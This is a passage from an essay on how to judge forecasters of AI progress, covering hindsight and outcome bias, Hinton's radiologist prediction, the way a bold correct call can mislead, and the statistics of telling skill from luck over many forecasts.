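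Some of the rise could be reasonable, since a person who learns the outcome may conclude that it was more likely than it had seemed. Fischhoff asked another 80 students, who also knew the outcome, to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. The probability still rose by 9.2 points. When 94 more students tried to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. Learning from the outcome doesn't justify these errors, because both groups were asked what someone who didn't know it would say.

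Fischhoff also describes a study of real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. So someone who says in 2026 that they always expected language models to work may be sincere but mistaken. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they have to learn.

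FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons. The other failure, like the Brazilian study, examined depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may be one study. The evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. But Chen's and Seda's groups both repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore an outcome, so neither tested whether people misremember their own forecasts.

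### Good results and good judgement

Knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems to have been (hindsight bias). It also changes how good a decision seems, even when everyone agrees on the odds (outcome bias). Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Ratings of the physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

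Those ratings probably understate the effect, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said the outcome should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. The result is clear and the sample is much larger than the original's, but the replication covers only one medical case.

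Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is usually the case when a forecaster gives a date and no reasons. With an AI forecast, people also dispute the probability itself, whereas everyone in the heart operation experiment knew that the risk was 8%. The outcome is therefore some evidence about who was right, and people show outcome bias only when they give it too much weight.

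Hindsight bias and outcome bias both count against a forecaster who was wrong. She seems to have missed something obvious, and her reasoning seems worse because it ended badly. The two biases have opposite effects on how a forecaster who was right is judged. Her reasoning seems better because it ended well, but her forecast seems less impressive because the result now looks obvious.

### What experts say when a forecast fails

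Forecasters retell their own records too. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on how specialists in world politics reacted when events seemed to confirm or refute their forecasts. He lists seven defences used by experts whose forecasts failed. They said that the conditions attached to the forecast were never met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted outcome had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Others said that politics is too chaotic to predict, that theirs had been the right mistake to make, or that an unlikely event had simply occurred.

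Any of these defences can be true, and Nate Silver reasonably used the last one for his 2016 election forecast. To test whether experts overused them, Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failed forecast should have changed their minds, according to CXO Advisory's summary of his 2005 book. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory, which gives some event an 80% chance, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence in her theory should fall from 70% to 40%. Experts who had been wrong generally changed their minds much less than they should have, and those who relied most on defences tended to keep their confidence. Tetlock found this especially among "hedgehogs", experts who explain most things with one big idea. The media prefer hedgehogs because they sound decisive, so the experts with the biggest reputations may be among the slowest to admit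 a mistake.

Claims to have been "almost right" are hard to judge because people's views of what nearly happened depend on the theory in question. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock, says that neither left nor right had foreseen Gorbachev, and that advisers on both sides explained their mistakes away. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan highlights a related finding that liberals thought fairly minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better.

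A forecaster's claim to have been almost right is more convincing when the evidence for it doesn't come from their own theory. Christiano, for example, could point out that AI only narrowly won Olympiad gold, on an exam with fewer hard problems than usual. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky, who had thought gold more likely than Christiano did, nearly had the less accurate forecast. Forecasters who narrowly succeed seldom mention how close the result was.

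"Off on timing" is the defence that matters most for AI, because so many AI forecasts are about dates. Herbert Simon used a version of it for his chess forecast. It is also the hardest defence to refute, since the event can always come later. But a forecaster who uses it should become less confident that the event will happen. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a certain method will produce human-level AI and thinks that, if it will, each five-year period that begins without such AI has an even chance of producing it. After ten years without it, she can still say that it is coming, but she should be only 50% sure of the method.

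### When "I was only early" is fair

A forecaster can fairly say that a delay was among the outcomes she expected only if she gave a spread of dates beforehand. Suppose two people are asked whether something will happen within five years. The first says 50% and spreads the remaining 50% over the next few decades, while the second says 99%. If it doesn't happen within five years, only the first can fairly use this defence.

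A forecaster should also have said in advance what might delay the event. Moravec did this when he argued in the 1970s that AI lacked computing power. Hinton's 2012 remark that computers had been too slow for neural networks came too late to count in the same way.

Finally, the event has to follow fairly soon after the obstacle disappears. A forecaster might have said in 2010 that driverless taxis would take ten to twenty years because sensors cost too much. If sensors became cheap in 2019 and the taxis arrived in 2022, she was right about the cause of the delay and roughly right about the timing. But if the taxis still couldn't handle rain once sensors were cheap, she named the wrong obstacle, and allowing more time wouldn't make her forecast right.

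### Foreseeing what but not when

Gwern thinks that good technological forecasts usually get the timing wrong. *Timing Technology* starts from a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers expected something like broadband and smartphones. Gwern finds their expectations "remarkably accurate", but notes that hardly any of the people in the book got rich from them. A technology becomes practical when several bottlenecks clear, and nobody can predict exactly when that will happen. Enthusiasts pursue an attractive idea year after year. Most of them fail, one arrives at the right moment, and afterwards people remember that one and forget the rest.

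Pets.com spent about $300 million trying to sell pet food online and collapsed. Chewy, which does much the same thing, was worth about $30 billion in 2021. Videophones appeared at the 1964 World's Fair and then flopped, and for decades people explained the failure by saying that nobody wants to be seen on the phone. But the idea was too early rather than wrong, and by 2012 Gwern's aunt was using an iPhone to video-call her daughter half a continent away.

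Virtual reality is a harder test of the argument. By Gwern's account, people foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough, and one generation of pioneers after another failed. Then Palmer Luckey founded Oculus, which launched the Rift headset in 2012, and sold the company to Facebook in 2014 for more than $2 billion. That history fits the argument, but Gwern also quotes Luckey as saying that someone could have built the Rift in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, and that nobody was paying attention. If Luckey is right, the opportunity stayed open for at least four years and anyone who checked the price of small screens each year could have found it, so finding it seems to have taken diligence more than luck.

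But Luckey was speaking after the headset had succeeded, when he already knew which design worked. Fischhoff's students also found the answer clear once they knew it. Prices from 2008 would show that the parts were affordable, but not that someone at the time would have known how to combine them. The example supports Gwern's claim that the idea was much easier to foresee than the date, but gives weaker support to the claim that the date could have been found only by luck.

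A more general weakness of Gwern's evidence is that pet food, videophones and smartphones come to mind because they all worked in the end. A list of good ideas that came too early leaves out forecasts of things that never worked, so it may make technologists look better at foreseeing *what* will work than they are. Gwern knows about this kind of selection and uses it to explain why people forget the failures behind each success. The Media Lab book is a fairer sample because Brand fixed its contents in 1988, but Gwern doesn't count how many of its forecasts came true.

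### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he allowed ten years at most, but people often leave out that longer limit. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that it would expire in November 2026, so the longer limit has now passed too.

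The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it did ten years ago, but still too few. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton has explained the mistake at least twice. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The last point is Tetlock's "off on timing" almost word for word. He conceded more in a June 2026 interview, published as Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He still said that AI was taking over the reading of scans on a "much slower time scale", and agreed that he had been "way early". But he gave two reasons that have nothing to do with the speed of AI progress.

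One explanation was that he had misjudged demand, because hospitals do more scans if AI makes them cheaper to read. The other was that he had misunderstood the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

The demand explanation is only partly convincing. If reading accounts for a third of the cost of a scan and AI halves the reading time, the scan becomes about a sixth cheaper, but the number of scans would have to double to give radiologists as much reading as before. A price cut of that size would rarely double demand, although faster reading could double the number of scans read if there were a backlog. Other causes have probably mattered more so far. Americans have got older, more of them have insurance, and Medicare and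 Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The time savings may also still be modest. One company's software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift.

Hinton's forecast therefore contains errors of both kinds. His claim that AI would read scans better than people may have been wrong mainly about the date. Another commenter, replying to the one who looked at the deadline's terms, thought that AI already beats the average radiologist on many tasks, and Hinton expects it to end up reading nearly all scans. If that happens by 2036, he will have been right about the capability but ten to fifteen years early. His advice to stop training radiologists will still have been wrong. A residency takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him in 2016 finished in about 2022, in the middle of a shortage. Hinton could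 have avoided this error at the time by asking a few radiologists what their work involved.

He does poorly on the tests for a fair "only early" defence. His range was narrow, he called the result obvious, and he did not mention the payment rules or any other obstacle. In the interview he said he didn't know for sure whether there would eventually be fewer radiologists than today, a much more modest claim than the coyote comparison.

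Later accounts of the forecast, including Hinton's own, have also exaggerated it. In 2016 Hinton said that AI would do *better* than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2026 he remembered predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which is a stronger claim with a shorter deadline. He also remembered a lecture at a hospital that he hadn't thought of as a public statement. When a clip of the interview spread that September, the conservative site Townhall wrote that he had predicted the end of the profession, and used his mistake to argue against regulating AI. The article quotes both of his reasons at length but leaves out his view that AI will eventually read nearly all scans.

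### Who keeps the record

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Hinton's forecast as made in 2016 and falsified in 2021, and omits the ten-year limit. It quotes the claim that AI would do better than radiologists, then refutes it by pointing out that the number of radiologists has grown. Some other entries are looser. Andrew Ng, a former head of AI at Baidu, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes less than a second, "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, but the archive supplies 2021. It also counts Mark Zuckerberg's description of one of Facebook's goals as a falsified prediction.

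A bigger problem is that the archive has only two labels, falsified and open, and so has no place for forecasts that come true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 forecasts at 90% confidence will supply it with about ten entries, as will someone who makes ten forecasts and gets them all wrong. The list is useful for showing that famous people have been overconfident about AI, but it can't show how often any of them was right.

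The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, keeps a complete record of its forecasts. In each edition, its writers make up to about ten forecasts for the following year. They grade them in the next edition, keeping the original wording and giving a reason for every grade. Of the 69 forecasts they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is enough for a critic to list only misses or an admirer to list only hits.

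The writers say their misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. This is the "off on timing" defence again, though here the writers offer it as a comment and leave the grade as a miss. Readers can see both the missed deadline and what happened later, and decide how much the delay matters.

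Forecasters who keep a complete record can still grade it in their own favor. Kurzweil, for example, graded his own predictions far more generously than outside volunteers did. The State of AI Report's success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% at the half credit its writers give them, and 67% if they count in full. Five of the ten forecasts it made in 2025 were partial hits.

It is also hard to say whether 48% is good. The writers point out that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because they mostly predict unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within a year. That is fair, but they don't publish a probability with each forecast. Getting 33 right out of 69 would show excellent calibration if they gave each forecast about an even chance, but bad overconfidence if they were 80% sure of each.

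## Does one bold prediction that came true show good judgment?

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. He was right, and became famous for it. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later forecasts. In January 2009 Roubini said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115.

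Keohane chose these failed predictions with hindsight, much as Roubini's admirers chose his successful one. But every failed prediction was too pessimistic, and someone who is usually pessimistic will be right when a crash comes. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that this pattern is general and that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement.

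### Why overreacting catches surprises

Denrell and Fang define forecasting ability as average accuracy over all of a person's forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the available information will seldom predict one, even when the latest evidence points to it. A forecaster who relies on intuition tends to give the latest evidence too much weight. Fang writes in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme outcomes.

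As an invented example, suppose a company's new products have sales Y, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of products score above 2, and these count as hits. Before each launch, forecasters see a test result S, equal to Y plus a random error with three times the variance of Y. Only a quarter of the variation in test results reflects real differences between products, so the best forecast is S/4. A forecaster who overreacts to the test forecasts S.

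| Forecaster | Forecast | Share of hits predicted | Share of predicted hits that come true | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | S/4 | Under 0.1% | 55% | 0.75 |
| Ignores the test | 0 | None | – | 1.00 |
| Overreacts | S | 58% | 8% | 3.00 |

The careful forecaster predicts a hit only when the test result is above 8, which almost never happens. The one who overreacts to the test predicts most of the hits, but would have been more accurate overall by ignoring it. A magazine that interviews whoever predicted last year's biggest hit will therefore almost always choose the worst forecaster of the three.

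Plain bias has the same effect. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to compare a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The outcomes again had a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

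Lerch and colleagues show that judges can avoid this mistake by sorting cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. A judge should ask how often a crash followed when the forecaster predicted one. In the table, the forecaster who overreacts predicted 58% of the crashes that happened, but a crash followed only 8% of that forecaster's crash predictions.

### The Wall Street Journal's economists

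Denrell and Fang tested their argument on Wall Street Journal surveys from July 2002 to July 2005, which asked about 50 economists every six months to forecast economic measures such as inflation and growth. They counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average prediction, and calculated how often each economist had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme. The economists who did this more often had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53, according to a critical post on Daily Speculations. The analyst with the most extreme successes, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) says in the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

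Sung Won Sohn, a member of the panel, was then the head of a bank holding company. He visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, concluded that people had money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 while other economists were lowering theirs. He finished first, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

The post on Daily Speculations objects that people who make extreme forecasts will naturally have large errors, which is Denrell and Fang's own point. Its other objection, that three years of data are too few, is stronger. The period covers at most seven surveys, and all the economists faced the same few surprises, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. A period with a financial crash in it might have produced a different ranking. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about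 28% of the variation in the economists' errors, so many economists must have been exceptions to the pattern.

The economists may also have been bold for reasons other than poor judgement. Denrell says he and Fang chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied the same panel's forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates, found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent economist probably gains more from standing out. Denrell and Fang's two laboratory experiments help address this problem because the participants had no clients to impress. The experiments gave the same basic result, that people whose wild bets paid off were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell adds that boldness in the laboratory seemed to depend on personality.

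In the interview, Denrell goes further and says that a successful bold prediction doesn't signal competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. Whether he is right depends on how many skilled forecasters there are and on what everyone else is doing.

### Picking winners afterwards

Suppose 1,000 people forecast AI progress. Ten are skilled and predict any given surprise half the time. The other 990 guess and predict it 2% of the time. When a surprise happens, about 5 skilled forecasters and 20 guessers will have predicted it, so only about 20% of the successful forecasters are skilled. If a second, independent surprise follows, an average of 2.5 skilled forecasters and 0.4 guessers will have predicted both, and the skilled share rises to about 86%.

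With these numbers, Denrell is right about one success but wrong about two. If only one of the 1,000 people were skilled, about 2% of those with one success and 38% of those with two would be skilled, and he would be right about both.

The second success is so informative only because it is independent of the first. Suppose both surprises come from one trend, such as rapid improvement in AI reasoning, and everyone who bet on the trend predicted both. The same 25 people are right twice, and the share who are skilled stays at 20%. If the two surprises are slightly less closely correlated, so that 90% of the skilled forecasters and 80% of the guessers among the 25 are right again, the share rises only to 22%.

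*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows the general rule behind these results, which is that how much a success reveals about ability depends on the ratio between the success rates of able and less able people, not on the difference. In the example, correctly predicting the first surprise multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 25, because skilled forecasters succeed 50% of the time and the others 2%. Correctly predicting an independent second surprise multiplies the odds by 25 again, but predicting one from the same trend multiplies them by only 90/80, or about 1.1.

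The example still overstates the skill of people who predict surprises, because its guessers rarely predict one. Suppose 100 of them predict a surprise every year, whatever the evidence. All 100 will be right when one comes, and the share of successful forecasters who are skilled falls from 20% to 4%. After a second surprise it falls to about 2%, because half the skilled forecasters miss it while all 100 are right again. In a population like this, a record of predicting surprises counts against a forecaster, as Denrell and Fang argue. The only way to identify the 100 is to count the years in which each forecaster predicted a surprise and none came.

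Telling readers that someone picked the successes afterwards may do little to keep them from being misled. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five start-ups worth over $1 billion. For each company, one group saw a founder who had graduated from college, and another saw a founder who had dropped out. Both groups had to acknowledge that there were plenty of examples of the other kind. They then bet real money on whether a graduate's or a dropout's start-up was more likely to reach $1 billion. People who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than people who had seen graduates. Someone who reads profiles of five people who foresaw the rise of language models could easily make a similar mistake about what makes a good forecaster.

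### Why the best record may not belong to the best forecaster

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found that a long run of successes can make the problem worse. The health site The Doctor Will See You Now describes their simulation of a 50-round game with five million players. Each player had a level of skill and a level of dependence, meaning how much success or failure in one round affected the chances in the next. The players who won all 50 rounds were not the most skilled, who averaged about 40 wins. Winning every round usually took strong dependence and a lucky start, after which one success led to another.

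The same can happen to forecasters who base all their predictions on one assumption. Suppose 500 careful forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI, judging each separately and getting each right 70% of the time. Another 500 people bet on a trend. Half of them assume AI progress will speed up and answer yes to everything, and half assume it will stall and answer no. Progress speeds up, and the answer to all ten questions is yes. About 14 of the careful forecasters get a perfect score, as do 250 of the people who bet on a trend. The careful forecasters have only about 5% of the perfect scores, but they have all the scores of seven, eight and nine.

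Pop music offers some evidence. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. The acts with the best prospects for their next single were those that peaked between 22 and 30. But songs spread by word of mouth, and a correct forecast doesn't make the next one come true, so the case for applying this to forecasters depends mainly on their shared assumptions.

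People find it hard to separate success from skill. According to the University of Warwick, 58% of the observers in Denrell and Liu's research assumed that the most successful performers were the most skilled, even though the observers had clear feedback and were rewarded for accuracy.

Someone who becomes known for one good forecast about AI may also be invited to talk to the companies that build it, and learn things there that would help anyone forecast better. Denrell and colleagues work through a case in which an early success raises everyone's later chances of success, and raises those of less able people most. Someone who succeeds once has a 60% chance of being able, and someone who succeeds twice has only a 64% chance. In a version where early failure hurts less able people badly, someone who fails and then succeeds has a 63% chance of being able, almost as high as someone who succeeded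 twice. So a forecaster who was wrong once, got little attention and was then right may deserve about as much trust as a famous one with two successes.

### Schmidt, Marcus and the Millennium problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of that class, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued for early timelines, put the chance of AI doing so by December 2027 at 7%.

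AI reached that milestone within two years. In mid-May 2026, a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that an AI model had resolved a problem dating from 1939. According to Todd, AI solved its first Millennium problem in September. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

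The median researcher's forecast was therefore very poor. A researcher who thought a solution had the same chance every year, and a 50% chance overall by 2054, gave about 4% to a solution by November 2026. Anyone who gave 40% put ten times as much probability on what happened. But the thousand researchers largely made the same mistake about how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". This one case isn't enough to show that Schmidt is a good forecaster or that Marcus is a bad one.

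Schmidt deserves some credit, but how much depends on what he said, and Todd's account gives neither a deadline nor a probability. "AI will be as good as a strong graduate student within a year" and "AI will solve a Millennium problem within two years" both predict rapid progress in mathematics, but before 2026 the first would have been moderately bold and the second extraordinary. People who remember the forecast could easily credit Schmidt with the second even if he said something closer to the first.

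Schmidt's other statements from that time are hard to score. In an interview dated 17 July 2025 and transcribed in The Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025), he agreed that AI was under-hyped and said that the natural limit on its growth was electricity, not chips. He was right that people expected too little, but his statement about electricity has no date. That December he told a Harvard audience that AI could think for itself in four years, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). That forecast has a date, the end of 2029, but people will disagree about whether an AI thinks for itself.

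Schmidt was also not alone in his expectations. Silicon Reckoner, a blog about mathematics and AI, discusses a Forbes article in which he set out what he calls the "San Francisco consensus". If many people in the AI industry shared his expectations, the events of 2026 support the whole group and are little evidence that Schmidt forecasts better than the rest of it. The results from May to November 2026 also all came from the same rapid improvement, so they count as little more than one success for him.

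Marcus's reputation has moved just as quickly. In August 2025, a month after Schmidt's forecast, Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, wrote that a backlash against AI was validating what Marcus had said for years. OpenAI had just bungled the release of GPT-5, and investors were worrying about a bubble. Fifteen months later Marcus was remembered for "pure fantasy". Each judgement rested on the most recent events. A bubble in AI shares and progress in AI mathematics are also separate questions, so Marcus could be right about one and wrong about the other.

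### When the bold forecast is the ordinary one

People who expected fast progress can reasonably object that Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was far from the average of the other forecasts, which works only if that average is sensible. If most forecasters are ignoring a clear trend, someone who follows it will look extreme even though the others are departing from the evidence. The economists on the Wall Street Journal's panel may not have been a good standard, since Mitchell and Pearce found that most of them could not beat a random walk, which in its simplest form forecasts no change.

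Todd's own mistakes show how this can happen. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a curve like this, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

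The second mistake makes a large difference. Suppose a system's score on some test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects it to gain another two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the start. One who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. If most people predict 10% and one person predicts 32%, the higher forecast looks reckless, though it is as simple an extrapolation as the others.

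Forecasting halfway between two trends is a poor way to express doubt about which will continue, even if it looks prudent, because neither trend predicts that result. Giving some probability to each trend is better. A forecaster who had put even a 40% chance on the faster trend would have been ready for what happened, without having to make a bold prediction.

After the May 2026 result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that there would no doubt be similar successes in other areas of mathematics in the coming months and years. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that this came true on 10 July. Most of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 would have thought this forecast wild, but by May 2026 it was an ordinary one. It required only that what had just worked would keep working, so Bloom's success shows good sense more than unusual foresight.

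By that summer, the cautious forecasts were the ones that needed special justification. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* listed several of the year's striking results but maintained that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. There may have been good reasons to think so, since mathematicians also choose problems and build theories. But anyone who expected AI to stop short of solving the most famous problems was predicting a break in the trend.

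The reply is weaker for forecasts made in 2024 or early 2025. Rising test scores made it reasonable to expect AI to get much better at problems with known answers. To extend that expectation to the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster also had to assume that the improvement would carry over to unsolved problems. Todd doubted this at the time because he thought there might be a larger gap between answering difficult questions and having new insights. The gap turned out to be small, but he could not have known that from test scores alone. A forecaster who, before May 2026, gave a reason to expect a small gap deserves more credit than one who only extrapolated from test scores.

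## How many forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

A long record is much better evidence of skill than one bold success, but it has to be longer than most people would guess. Even if every question is independent and one forecaster knows the true odds, it can take hundreds of questions to tell her apart from a slightly worse forecaster.

### The basic calculation

Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and a rival always says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and she loses 0.13. Her average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 per question.

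Luck on a single question is about nine times as large as the average gap of 0.01. The gap on each question is either +0.07 or −0.13, and its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.0917. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average gap, known as its standard error, falls to 0.0917/√n. Statisticians usually start to take a gap seriously when it reaches about two standard errors. For a gap of 0.01, that requires (2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² questions, or about 336.

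With fewer questions, the worse forecaster often scores better. Over ten questions, the rival who says 60% wins whenever six or fewer of the events happen, which is 35% of the time. The rival still wins 12% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% over 336. At 336 questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is two standard errors, but the actual lead will be smaller half the time, so a strict judge would want more questions. An 80% chance of seeing a lead of at least two standard errors takes about 680.

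The number falls quickly as the disagreement grows:

| Rival's forecast, if the true chance is 70% | Questions needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1,344 |
| 60% | 336 |
| 50% | 84 |
| 40% | 38 |
| 20% | 14 |

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. Over 100 questions, there is a 16% chance that a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points will beat one who always gives the true probability. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

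Real judges never know the true chances, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two forecasters directly. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, a judge needs to see a lead of more than 0.02 over 100 questions to be fairly confident that they differ in ability. MacKay attributes to luck a 0.002 win over 64 matches in a mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament, against a head of department who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds.

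People who forecast AI often disagree by far more than ten percentage points. Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030, and some of her critics would have said 50% or more. With disagreements that large, a couple of dozen independent questions might be enough to tell skill from luck. But even that many independent questions about AI are hard to find.

### Why questions about AI are worth less

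If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of r, then n questions are only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The average of n independent gaps, each with variance s², has variance s²/n. Correlation raises this to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never falls below rs², however many questions the judge adds.

| Questions asked | Worth, if r = 0.01 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
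|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 336 | 77 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between questions is 0.1, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than ten independent questions. Matching 336 independent questions would require a correlation below 0.003.

AI questions are correlated because they share causes, such as cheaper compute. A few companies also do most of the spending, so most milestones would be delayed if their investors lost confidence. A new training method can raise scores on many tests at once.

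A little shared luck is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose there is an even chance that compute, spending and methods develop well over some period. If they do, each AI milestone on a list has an 85% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 55% chance. Beforehand, every milestone has a 70% chance, so a forecaster who says 70% is exactly right. The correlation between any two milestones is about 0.1.

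After thousands of questions, either about 85% or about 55% of the milestones will have happened. If it's about 85%, the better forecaster beats the rival who says 60% by 0.04 per question. If it's about 55%, she loses by 0.02. She therefore wins only half the time, and asking more questions about the same period doesn't help her.

Asking about new periods does help. The State of AI Report made 69 forecasts in its editions from 2018 to 2025. If r were 0.1 within each edition and zero between editions, they would be worth about 39 independent forecasts. If r were 0.1 throughout, they would be worth fewer than nine. The growth of compute affected every edition, but the report also covers takeovers and trade policy, so the true figure is probably in between.

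Shared luck also matters less if each of two forecasters expects faster progress than the other on some questions. Suppose one is more optimistic about robotics and less optimistic about mathematics. A general speed-up helps her on the robotics questions and hurts her on the mathematics questions, so much of the shared luck cancels. Forecasters rarely disagree about AI in this way, because someone who expects one milestone sooner usually expects the others sooner too.

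### What one bet can settle

The likelihood ratio determines how far a single result should shift a judge's trust between two forecasters. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. In the bet on Olympiad gold, Yudkowsky gave the outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio is two. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while one who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour Christiano, but only by two to one.

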